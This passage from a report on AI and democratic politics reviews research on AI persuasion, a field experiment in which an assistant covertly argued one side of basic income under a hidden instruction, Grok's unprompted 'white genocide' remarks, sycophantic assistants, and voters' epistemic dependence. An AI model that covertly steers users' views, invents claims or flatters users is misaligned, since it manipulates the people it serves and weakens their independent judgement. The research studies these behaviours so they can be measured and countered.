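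Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do to persuade, came last. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over generic ones. It found no clear gain from interaction either, whereas in the British experiments conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

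People with little money could copy the method in the third row of the table. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's mind. At every turn the assistant wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, the same as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

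Most of the methods that increased persuasion also increased the number of checkable claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. But accuracy fell. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply as many facts as possible, compared with 78% under other instructions.

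The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell further but it did not become more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arose because a model asked for 25 facts runs out of good ones. The researchers estimate that an assistant combining all the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average and make 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them (six or seven) inaccurate.

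Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Instructing a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), this instruction made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

### Assistants against adverts, debaters and canvassers

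Whether a 10-point effect is large depends on how persuasive campaigns already are. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. A year later, Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on more than 19,000 people and found them more persuasive than adverts. A conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The minimum wage advert failed to play, so that comparison relies on an estimate from the earlier study. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least.

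Adverts are a weak comparison for AI persuasion because they cannot respond to the reader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore compared AI models with people. British participants discussed a policy by text with a partner, without being told whether it was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

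| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

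The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were hardly more persuasive.

Speed explains most of the AI's lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

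People cannot check an assistant's claims as fast as it makes them, even though a conversation full of reasons looks like the respectful kind of persuasion that the Leeds focus groups accepted. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds. Participants could hardly tell good claims from bad. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

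The contest favoured the AI in some ways. It took place in writing, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders were strangers. A relative, such as Nomsa's son, may be more persuasive than a stranger who writes well. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

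### From opinions to signatures

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, sign a petition or give money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a non-political chat.

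Across models and instructions, the effect on opinions was unrelated to the effect on petition signing. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change minds and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. A mixture of techniques, such as appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, raised it by almost 24. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

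Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament and signs after a reminder is pursuing her own aim, so her agency, in Sen's terms, may well have grown. This is less clear for someone who signs because the assistant made refusing feel awkward.

An experiment on donations gave a similar result. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers added 6.6 pence to the average gift and Claude added 21.3. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are also small acts, and nobody has shown that a conversation can change what people do when the act takes much more effort or money.

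### Eight weeks of quiet argument

An assistant in ordinary use has to wait for a chance to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens then. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who joined first used it for four weeks, for example to plan trips or check political claims, so that they would come to know it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

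- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone;
- 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant;
- 632 people kept the unmodified assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Under the hidden instruction, the model was to raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, argue its side in no more than a sentence or two, and do so at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily. AI companies also have an interest in it as a response to job losses. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

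Even so, after five weeks only a third of the first group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60%.

| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a ballot vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

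If opinions followed a bell curve, an open conversation would move the average person past 64% of the comparison group, and the quiet version past 51%. The quiet effect was barely detectable, and the one-point change in the hypothetical ballot could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no effect in the weekly surveys before the end of the study.

### Why rarity is only half the explanation

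The obvious reason for such a small effect is that many people never got the message. One can correct for this. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing against their view by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% because it leaves out mentions that did not argue the assigned side, as well as arguments people would have met anyway.) If the instruction did nothing to people who never met such an argument, the whole effect came from those 51 in 100:

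0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The effect on the people reached is still only about a fifth of the 0.36 in the open conversation. If they had moved as far as the people in that conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The roughly tenfold gap therefore combines a factor of two, because half the people were not reached, and a factor of five, because those who were reached hardly moved.

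The models themselves do not explain the weak effect, since in a separate experiment the same two shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when people sat down to discuss it. A similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably also had a larger effect, 0.17 standard deviations, when participants were paid to talk about social media. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a discussion. In a typical conversation where the assistant mentioned basic income in passing, it devoted about 54 words to the subject, compared with 212 in an open discussion. Repeating the remark did not help, as people whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but did not change their opinions any further.

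Timing may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, but that of the quiet remarks days or weeks later. In the British experiments with 19 models, about 40% of the effect was left after a month. If the 0.36 faded at that rate, it would be about 0.14 a month later, twice the quiet effect rather than five times. Consistent with fading, people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey showed an effect of 0.14 among those reached, though they may differ from others in ways unrelated to timing. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which could have shown how fast the open conversation's effect faded, but dropped it because the quiet effect was so small.

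### Grok, and what could make hidden steering stronger

An assistant can reach more people with a subject by raising it whether or not it is relevant to the conversation. Grok brought up "white genocide" even in replies about baseball and sinus treatments, and users quickly noticed. Nobody measured whether this changed anyone's views.

Velez and colleagues argue that companies face this trade-off in general, because whatever makes steering stronger also makes it easier to notice. Even with their restrained assistant, users were slightly more likely than the control group to find it biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it just as much and used it just as often during the study, so the evidence that steering would hurt a company commercially is so far limited to users' stated intentions.

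The experiment tested a hidden instruction on one issue over eight weeks of use. The participants were paid volunteers who knew they might see persuasive material. The result could be different if any of these conditions changed.

An assistant has more chances to influence voters in an important election, because many more people ask about politics as the vote approaches. But voters have firmer views on presidential candidates than on basic income, and the people who bring up politics with a chatbot tend to be the most engaged, who are the hardest to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in such an election. A small effect can still matter in a close race, because if one voter in a hundred switches sides, the margin changes by two points.

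A company could also retrain the model instead of adding an instruction. Choosing replies for their persuasive effect added 2.3 points for open models but less than one point for commercial ones. Retraining would probably make each remark more effective without giving the model more occasions to make one. Someone could detect the change by comparing the model's answers over time, but not by reading the system prompt.

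The most serious gap in the evidence may be the effect of biased sources, such as the party newspaper that models often cited in Japan, because these sources affect answers to users who asked about the subject and are paying attention. No field experiment has tested them. In a University of Washington experiment that GeekWire describes, chatbots with a built-in political bias nudged both Democrats and Republicans towards views opposed to their own, which suggests that a slant can persuade people who do not share it.

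Longer use might build trust, and people who trusted the assistant beforehand did move somewhat more (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew. However, eight weeks is short when people may keep one assistant for years. A company that wanted to shift opinion generally to the left or right would also have opportunities in far more conversations than a company promoting a single cause, though outside testers would have more answers in which to detect the attempt.

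### Chatbots that campaigns run themselves

Political campaigns can use AI to persuade voters openly, and American campaigns reportedly already use it to exchange text messages with voters. Bailey and Torres note that campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political adverts in the 2024 cycle. They add that a cheap chatbot could let a poorly funded candidate hold conversations that once took a large staff. But wealthy campaigns can buy the same tools, and the companies that build the models decide which positions the models can be used to promote.

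Such a chatbot can reach only voters who are willing to talk to it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign contact. The contact aimed either to inform or to persuade, and came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. People in both countries found AI contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and trusted the organisation behind it less. An openly persuasive purpose had similar effects. The participants did not have a real conversation, and AI did not make them clearly less willing to take part. Still, these results give campaigns a reason not to disclose that they are using AI or trying to persuade.

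### The same method against false beliefs

Conversations with AI can correct false beliefs as well as win support for a policy. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. This effect is far larger than the benefit to Brazilians of seeing fewer rumours on WhatsApp. Other experiments, however, have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories.

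In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used AI to prebunk election rumours, which means refuting them before people meet them. In the two weeks before the 2024 US vote, 5,432 registered voters either chatted with an AI or read an article it had written. Some got material refuting rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, and the rest got neutral material about voting. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours.

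The refutation immediately lowered belief, which had averaged 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, by 0.32 points, and the reduction was still 0.20 points after the election. It also reduced belief in rumours it had not covered by almost half a point, so people seem to have learned something they could apply to other rumours. Trust in the national count rose by 0.16 points before the vote, but this gain was no longer detectable afterwards, when Trump's victory raised Republicans' trust by far more.

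The article did about as well as the chatbot, though only 624 people read it, too few to detect a small difference. If the two work equally well, the article has a practical advantage, because someone who believes a rumour has to choose to open a conversation with an assistant. Nomsa probably would not do that, but Lindiwe could forward her an article.

### Labels, warnings and accusations of bias

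Telling people that a message comes from AI does little by itself to change how persuasive it is. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans that Hedrih (2026) describes, labels naming AI or a human expert as the author did not change how persuasive a message was, although most people believed the labels.

Warning people that an assistant may be trying to persuade them can reduce its influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their view of housing policy or another political topic. Some first read a few sentences explaining that such models can sound confident, can follow instructions to persuade, and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Also telling people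 which side the model would argue had no further effect.

The 48% figure averages percentage reductions across topics. Measured in points, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of 8.4 without it, or about a quarter. The true protection is uncertain within that range, but an app could easily show the one-paragraph warning to every user. Participants read it just before the conversation, so a notice shown once, at installation, might protect users much less.

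Suspicion also weakens honest persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans and try to correct an economic misconception each of them held. The correction was 28% less effective when people first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. A politician who calls every assistant biased can therefore make supporters less receptive to accurate corrections as well as to manipulation. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning has the same drawback. To find out, researchers could show the warning before two conversations, one that corrects a false belief and one that argues for a false claim, and see whether it weakens only the second.

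## Epistemic dependence on AI assistants

Most voters cannot check an AI assistant's answers for themselves, so they miss accurate corrections if they distrust every assistant and absorb mistakes if they trust every one. Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for believing something because another party vouches for it, without being able to check the reasons oneself. People depend on others in this way for most of what they know, so any harm must come from depending on the wrong source or from what dependence does to a person's own abilities.

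### Why dependence can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig listed some of his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He had no evidence for any of them. He could have investigated any one of them, but not all, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

Hardwig considers an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who does not and might not understand it. The layperson can still have good reasons to think the expert has done the necessary research, and Hardwig holds that this is enough to make believing the claim rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on judging everything alone would end up with cruder and less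 reliable beliefs.

Scientists also depend on one another. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

This argument supports relying on an assistant only if the chain of people vouching for a claim ends with someone who has the evidence, and the user has reason to think it does. When Clara asks about a registration deadline and the assistant finds the county's website, the chain ends at the election office. If the assistant answers from its training alone, the chain may end at an article about a repealed law, and Clara can't tell the difference. Grounding the answer in a source gives her a reason to think the chain ends with someone who knows the deadline.

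Hardwig also restricts his argument to claims for which there is evidence. His argument therefore covers deadlines, voting records and the effect of rent control on construction. But it only partly covers whom to vote for, because that also depends on what the voter wants, and no expert has better evidence about that than the voter does. Depending on an assistant for a candidate's record is therefore much easier to defend than depending on it for deciding how to vote.

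### Testing an assistant as one would test an expert

Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), objects that Hardwig's account makes the layperson's trust in experts blind. He asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and names five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record. Citizens can use all five to judge an AI assistant, with varying success.

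Novices usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they don't know whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But they can watch experts debate, and if one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is weaker evidence, since practised debaters can seem better informed than they are. This warning applies especially to assistants, which reply fluently whether or not they are right. Participants in the British persuasion experiments could hardly tell conversations full of false claims from accurate ones. Clara could ask an assistant for the best objections to its answer, but the same model would write both sides of the debate.

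The value of checking an answer with a second assistant depends on whether the two make independent errors. Suppose Clara thinks it equally likely that a ballot measure would or would not raise her rent, and an assistant that gets such questions right 80% of the time answers that it would. She should now be 80% confident. If a second assistant, equally reliable and with independent errors, agrees, her confidence should rise to 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If the second assistant always repeats the first one's answer, her confidence should stay at 80%. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that agreement can count as evidence even when opinions are not independent. This is plausible if people choose with some care whom to follow, since a large following is then some evidence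 of the guru's reliability.

Assistants learn from much of the same text and search the same web, so their errors overlap. In the 2026 audit of voting information in ten states, five of six assistants gave the same outdated deadline for fixing a signature in Arizona. About 12% of the English answers in that audit were wrong. If the assistants made errors independently at that rate, at least five of the six would be wrong on the same question about once in 7,400 questions. The audit asked only 150 ordinary questions. So when two assistants agree, Clara has less reason to trust their answer than if two unrelated people with the same accuracy agreed.

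Nobody licenses assistants to answer political questions, so a good result in an outside audit is the closest thing they have to a credential. Few voters read audits, and a company can replace the audited model a month after the results are published.

Interests are easier to learn about. Hardwig thinks suspicion of an expert's motives matters more for laypeople than for colleagues, because colleagues can test the expert's arguments and laypeople can only accept or reject them. A user can find out that Elon Musk owns xAI and takes sides in politics, but this does not show which of Grok's answers his politics affect, if any.

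For an ordinary citizen, the most useful test of an AI assistant's reliability is its track record, because some claims that only experts can make are easy for anyone to check later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Citizens can ask an assistant about things they already know or will soon find out, such as which district they live in or how their councillor voted on street lighting. The test questions need to resemble the ones they will later rely on the assistant to answer, because an assistant that does well on national politics may fail on questions about their town.

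All five tests work better on the people an assistant cites than on the assistant itself. If the assistant reports that the tenants' union opposes a measure and the landlords' association supports it, Clara can weigh their interests, which she can't do if it reports only that the measure would probably reduce construction.

### Shortcuts that citizens already use

Some political scientists doubt that citizens need to know much. Samuel Popkin, in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), argued that voters reason sensibly from little information by using cues such as party labels, endorsements and what a candidate does on the campaign trail. In 1988, Arthur Lupia surveyed Californians who had just voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. He reported in a 1994 article that those who knew little about the measures but knew which one the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed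 voters.

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explain when such shortcuts work. Listeners can learn from a speaker who they believe is knowledgeable and shares their interests. If they are unsure that the speaker shares their interests, they can still learn from one who risks exposure or a penalty for lying. The insurance industry was a useful cue because voters knew what it wanted.

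On this account, an assistant can be excellent at finding shortcuts for voters. It can list in seconds who has endorsed each of ten ballot measures, which would take a voter an evening. But the assistant's own verdict can be a poor shortcut, because the conditions for relying on it are harder to meet. Its knowledge varies by subject, its interests are unclear, and its maker seldom faces consequences for a false answer in a private chat.

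Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, are more critical of shortcuts. They argue that citizens overwhelmed by complex policy fall back on partisan cues and emotional reactions, and that this makes public discussion worse. Both views can be right, because a cue that helps someone vote in line with her interests may not help her explain her vote to a neighbour.

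### Loss of practice

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Democracy, Epistemic Agency, and AI* (2022) that citizens need epistemic agency, meaning control over how they form and revise their beliefs. He worries that AI could weaken people's trust in their own ability to do this and give them fewer chances to practise it.

No experiment has followed voters long enough to show whether they lose the skill. The closest evidence comes from seven experiments on how deeply people learn, in which Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had 10,462 people learn about a topic through either a language model or a web search. People who used the model developed shallower knowledge even when both methods supplied the same core facts, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). The proposed reason is that a finished summary spares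 people the work of finding sources and fitting them together.

The participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 independent evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, found the advice written after using a model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

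These experiments did not measure political knowledge, so they apply to politics only by analogy. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a real stake might have tried harder.

These results seem to conflict with the British trial in which people learned about political topics equally well from assistants and search engines. But that trial asked people to rate statements as true or false, whereas Melumad and Yun asked them to explain a subject to someone else. A voter could judge statements about rent control equally well after using either tool and still argue less well about it after using an assistant. If that holds for politics, assistants mainly weaken citizens' ability to take part in debate, which true-or-false tests don't measure.

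*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of web traffic, found that people who took up language models visited a wider range of sites and increasingly combined the models with search engines. This is evidence against the view that users read one answer and stop. However, people who choose to adopt the models may differ from those who don't, and visiting more sites does not prove that someone weighs the evidence better.

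Repeated use may also change whom people turn to. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third. In all three groups, people found the model more competent and useful each day and felt closer to it. Personalisation did not speed up these changes.

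After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or a subject expert. Comfort with asking people fell in the group without personalisation and in the group whose model remembered earlier conversations. It held steady in the group whose model had the questionnaire profile, perhaps because that model behaved more obviously like a machine.

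The study also tested over-reliance. The model suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. They thought their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more impossible suggestions. People whose model had remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this finding was exploratory and could be due to chance.

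Every group used an AI, so Akbulut and colleagues cannot show how much attitudes would have changed over five days without one. Extending their results from relationships to politics also relies on an analogy. If the analogy holds, the people most affected would be opinion leaders, such as the friends Rand consulted after an AI tool had suggested school board candidates. When a voter finds it easier to ask a chatbot than a neighbour, the voter gets an answer, but both the voter and the neighbour miss the argument they might have had.

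### Flattery and firmer views

A flattering assistant could harden political opinions by confirming what the user already thinks. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Participants discussed political topics such as gun control, abortion and immigration with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an unmodified model.

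*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) cites an early version of the study, in which the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and the unmodified model did not significantly increase extremity. These shifts are much smaller than the roughly 10 points that a persuasive conversation can produce. They might add up for someone who often talks politics with a flattering assistant, but no one has measured this.

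One-sided facts caused most of the effect on opinions. Validation made the conversation enjoyable, but flattery without facts had little effect on how extreme opinions were. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a biased choice of true examples can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a user has to guess the rule behind number sequences. The rule is "any rising numbers", but the user guesses "numbers that rise by two". A sycophantic assistant offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. These sequences fit both rules, so the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. A sequence such as 3, 7, 20 would have exposed the mistake. If a user thinks immigration lowers wages, an assistant could mislead them in the same way by citing only the studies that agree.

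But a somewhat sycophantic assistant can still moderate people's leanings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot before deciding or decided straight away. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would move these people further apart.

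The remaining 38% of the considerations probably explain this. Someone deciding alone may think of few reasons against her own leaning, and even a biased list adds some opposing reasons. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people converged less, but they did not move further apart than people who had used no chatbot.

Most of the 30 decisions were economic, such as how much money to invest or give away. Only a few concerned policy, including one about a measure that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation. People seldom build their identity around such choices, as some do around guns or abortion, so the convergence may be weaker in politics. Still, in both sets of experiments, ordinary models did not harden views and deliberately flattering ones did more harm.

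The remaining worry is that ordinary assistants become more flattering as they learn about a user. Conlon and Schwardmann found their ordinary chatbot about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, but they compared only the models' first replies. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI programs posing as users with various political views held longer conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of the conversations, most strongly with extreme users. No people took part, so the audit does not show how this affects users. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* suggests the effect has a limit. Earlier conversations made models mirror users' political views only if those conversations revealed something about the views, and users said the models had understood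 their politics correctly about half the time.

Flattery might also make people less willing to reconsider their part in a quarrel. Cheng et al. (2026) found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that a flattering model made participants more convinced that they were right in real personal conflicts. The study did not cover politics, but taking part in democracy also requires people to consider that an opponent may have a point.

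### Shared errors and a few owners

Mistakes do more damage when many people make the same one. Suppose a million voters ask about a ballot measure, and 10% get an answer that points them to the wrong side. If the errors are unrelated, about 50,000 voters are misled toward each side, and their votes cancel out to within a few hundred. If the errors all come from one faulty source, 100,000 voters are misled toward the same side.

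John Wihbey, who studies media and technology at Northeastern University, describes a slower version of the problem in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (2024). AI models learn from past data, but democratic politics often depends on things people have not yet said, such as a grievance nobody has written down or a preference that forms during a debate. If AI shapes more of what the public knows, and later models learn from the result, public knowledge could increasingly consist of recycled material.

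Two observations fit this concern: assistants repeat outdated voting rules, and many errors in their voter guides come from AI-written websites. But neither shows that public opinion has become more uniform or less able to change, which is the larger part of Wihbey's claim.

Shared errors are also easier to fix than scattered ones. A company can correct an outdated deadline for everyone in an afternoon, whereas nobody can find and correct every neighbour who passes on the wrong date. This advantage depends on outsiders finding the error and on the company choosing to act, so it is greatest where journalists and researchers are watching and smallest for Ruth's town.

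Control by a few companies would be a problem even if their assistants made no mistakes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how AI companies have been drawn into partisan disputes, with conservatives complaining that chatbots are biased and liberals complaining about Silicon Valley executives' political ties. A hidden instruction had little effect in the basic income experiment, so owners may have more influence through their choice of sources. Citizens without another good source depend on an owner's goodwill, even if the owner never abuses this power.

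### Designs that ask more of the user

CivicChats, a tool that Chenhao Tan's team at the University of Chicago built for ballot measures, tries to help users reason without giving them a conclusion. According to the university, users can choose among three modes. One explains a measure and the main considerations on each side, another argues against the user's position, and the third asks what values underlie that position and what would change the user's mind. Users can record their position as yes, no or undecided and change it as they go. The team also built CivicEval, which scores conversations for even-handedness, sycophancy and whether the chatbot challenged the user appropriately.

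An ordinary assistant could borrow parts of this. It could present the competing considerations before any conclusion, so that users think about both sides first. It could offer two or three options with the reason someone might choose each, which would also restore the disagreement between experts that Goldman's tests require. Or it could deliberately slow users down, for example by asking for their own reasons before it answers. Formosa, Kashyap and Sahebi (2024), in *Generative AI and the Future of Democratic Citizenship*, think that assistants which supply both sides and probe for weak points could help weaker arguers catch up with stronger ones.

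Such designs must not make life harder for the people they are meant to help. Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI should reduce the effort of getting information but not the effort of thinking about it. Three long arguments would make it harder for a slow reader like Ruth to get information. One spoken question about what matters most to her would take little effort to answer and still leave the decision with her.

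It is less certain whether people want to be challenged. When Rathje and colleagues offered a choice, people consistently picked flattering chatbots over disagreeable ones, and considered the flattering ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed stronger content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of a model. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and to disagree politely when appropriate. On five-point scales, users rated it 0.78 points lower on respect and 0.52 points lower on trust than the ordinary version.

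That version was also the most reliable. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the models to accept wrong answers, and the objective version was right in the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary one. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, but their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary one. This is a gain only if they had been too confident, which the study did not measure. Naveed and Fain also cannot separate the effect of the disagreement from that of the tone, so a warmer assistant that disagreed just as much might have done better.

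Users gained nothing from extra flattery in either Naveed and Fain's study or Conlon and Schwardmann's, and those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Companies therefore have little reason to make assistants more flattering, but they may lose approval if they make them less so.

People may be more open to challenge when it comes from an unexpected side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), US Democrats and Republicans talked with chatbots that represented one party or the other. The chatbots reduced polarisation when they defied expectations, either by disagreeing with users from their own party or by agreeing with users from the opposing one.

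These experiments assigned people to a chatbot or offered them a choice during a paid session, so none shows whether voters would open a tool like CivicChats on their own. Building the two-sided answer into the assistants people already use would reach more voters, provided they could still ask for a short answer.

The Chicago team is running a user study that compares the three modes with chatbot-free ways of learning about a measure. It will assess how well voters understand the measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are, and how well they justify their position. Asking the same people to judge a new measure without the tool a few weeks later would also test whether the extra effort had built a skill.

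## Using assistants to write to officials and deal with public offices

Citizens also claim benefits, answer official letters, object to plans and ask their representatives for help, and most of this takes writing. In these cases the citizen already has an aim and wants help with the paperwork, whereas in the petition experiments an assistant persuaded people to act.

### What people ask for

The largest study of such requests is by Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, who analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 in three public collections:

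| Collection | How conversations entered it | Conversations | Share political |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | users of public ChatGPT services agreed to the release of their chats | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat | visitors to a site for comparing models accepted its terms | 991,075 | 3.9% |
| ShareChat | users of five assistants created public links to their chats | 129,337 | 18.7% |

Across all three, 3.9% of conversations were political. A broad filter first removed messages that clearly had nothing to do with politics, and two language models then read the remaining user messages, but not the assistants' replies. A message counted as political if it concerned real public power or governing. This included elections, courts and taxes, as well as complaints to agencies and questions about how a benefit works, but not role play or office politics. A conversation counted as political if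 it contained at least one political message.

Zu checked the labels against human judgements of 3,000 messages, and they matched in 85% of cases. The model used for the main results identified 92% of the messages that people considered political, but people did not consider 23% of the messages it labelled political to be so. The figure of 3.9% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

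Of 248,935 political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. Organising, mobilising and explicit requests for help with an agency or a legal matter together made up just over 1%. That last figure understates how often people sought help in dealing with public offices, because a request to draft a complaint could count as writing. In WildChat, about 18.7% of political conversations were about government services and only 4.8% were about elections.

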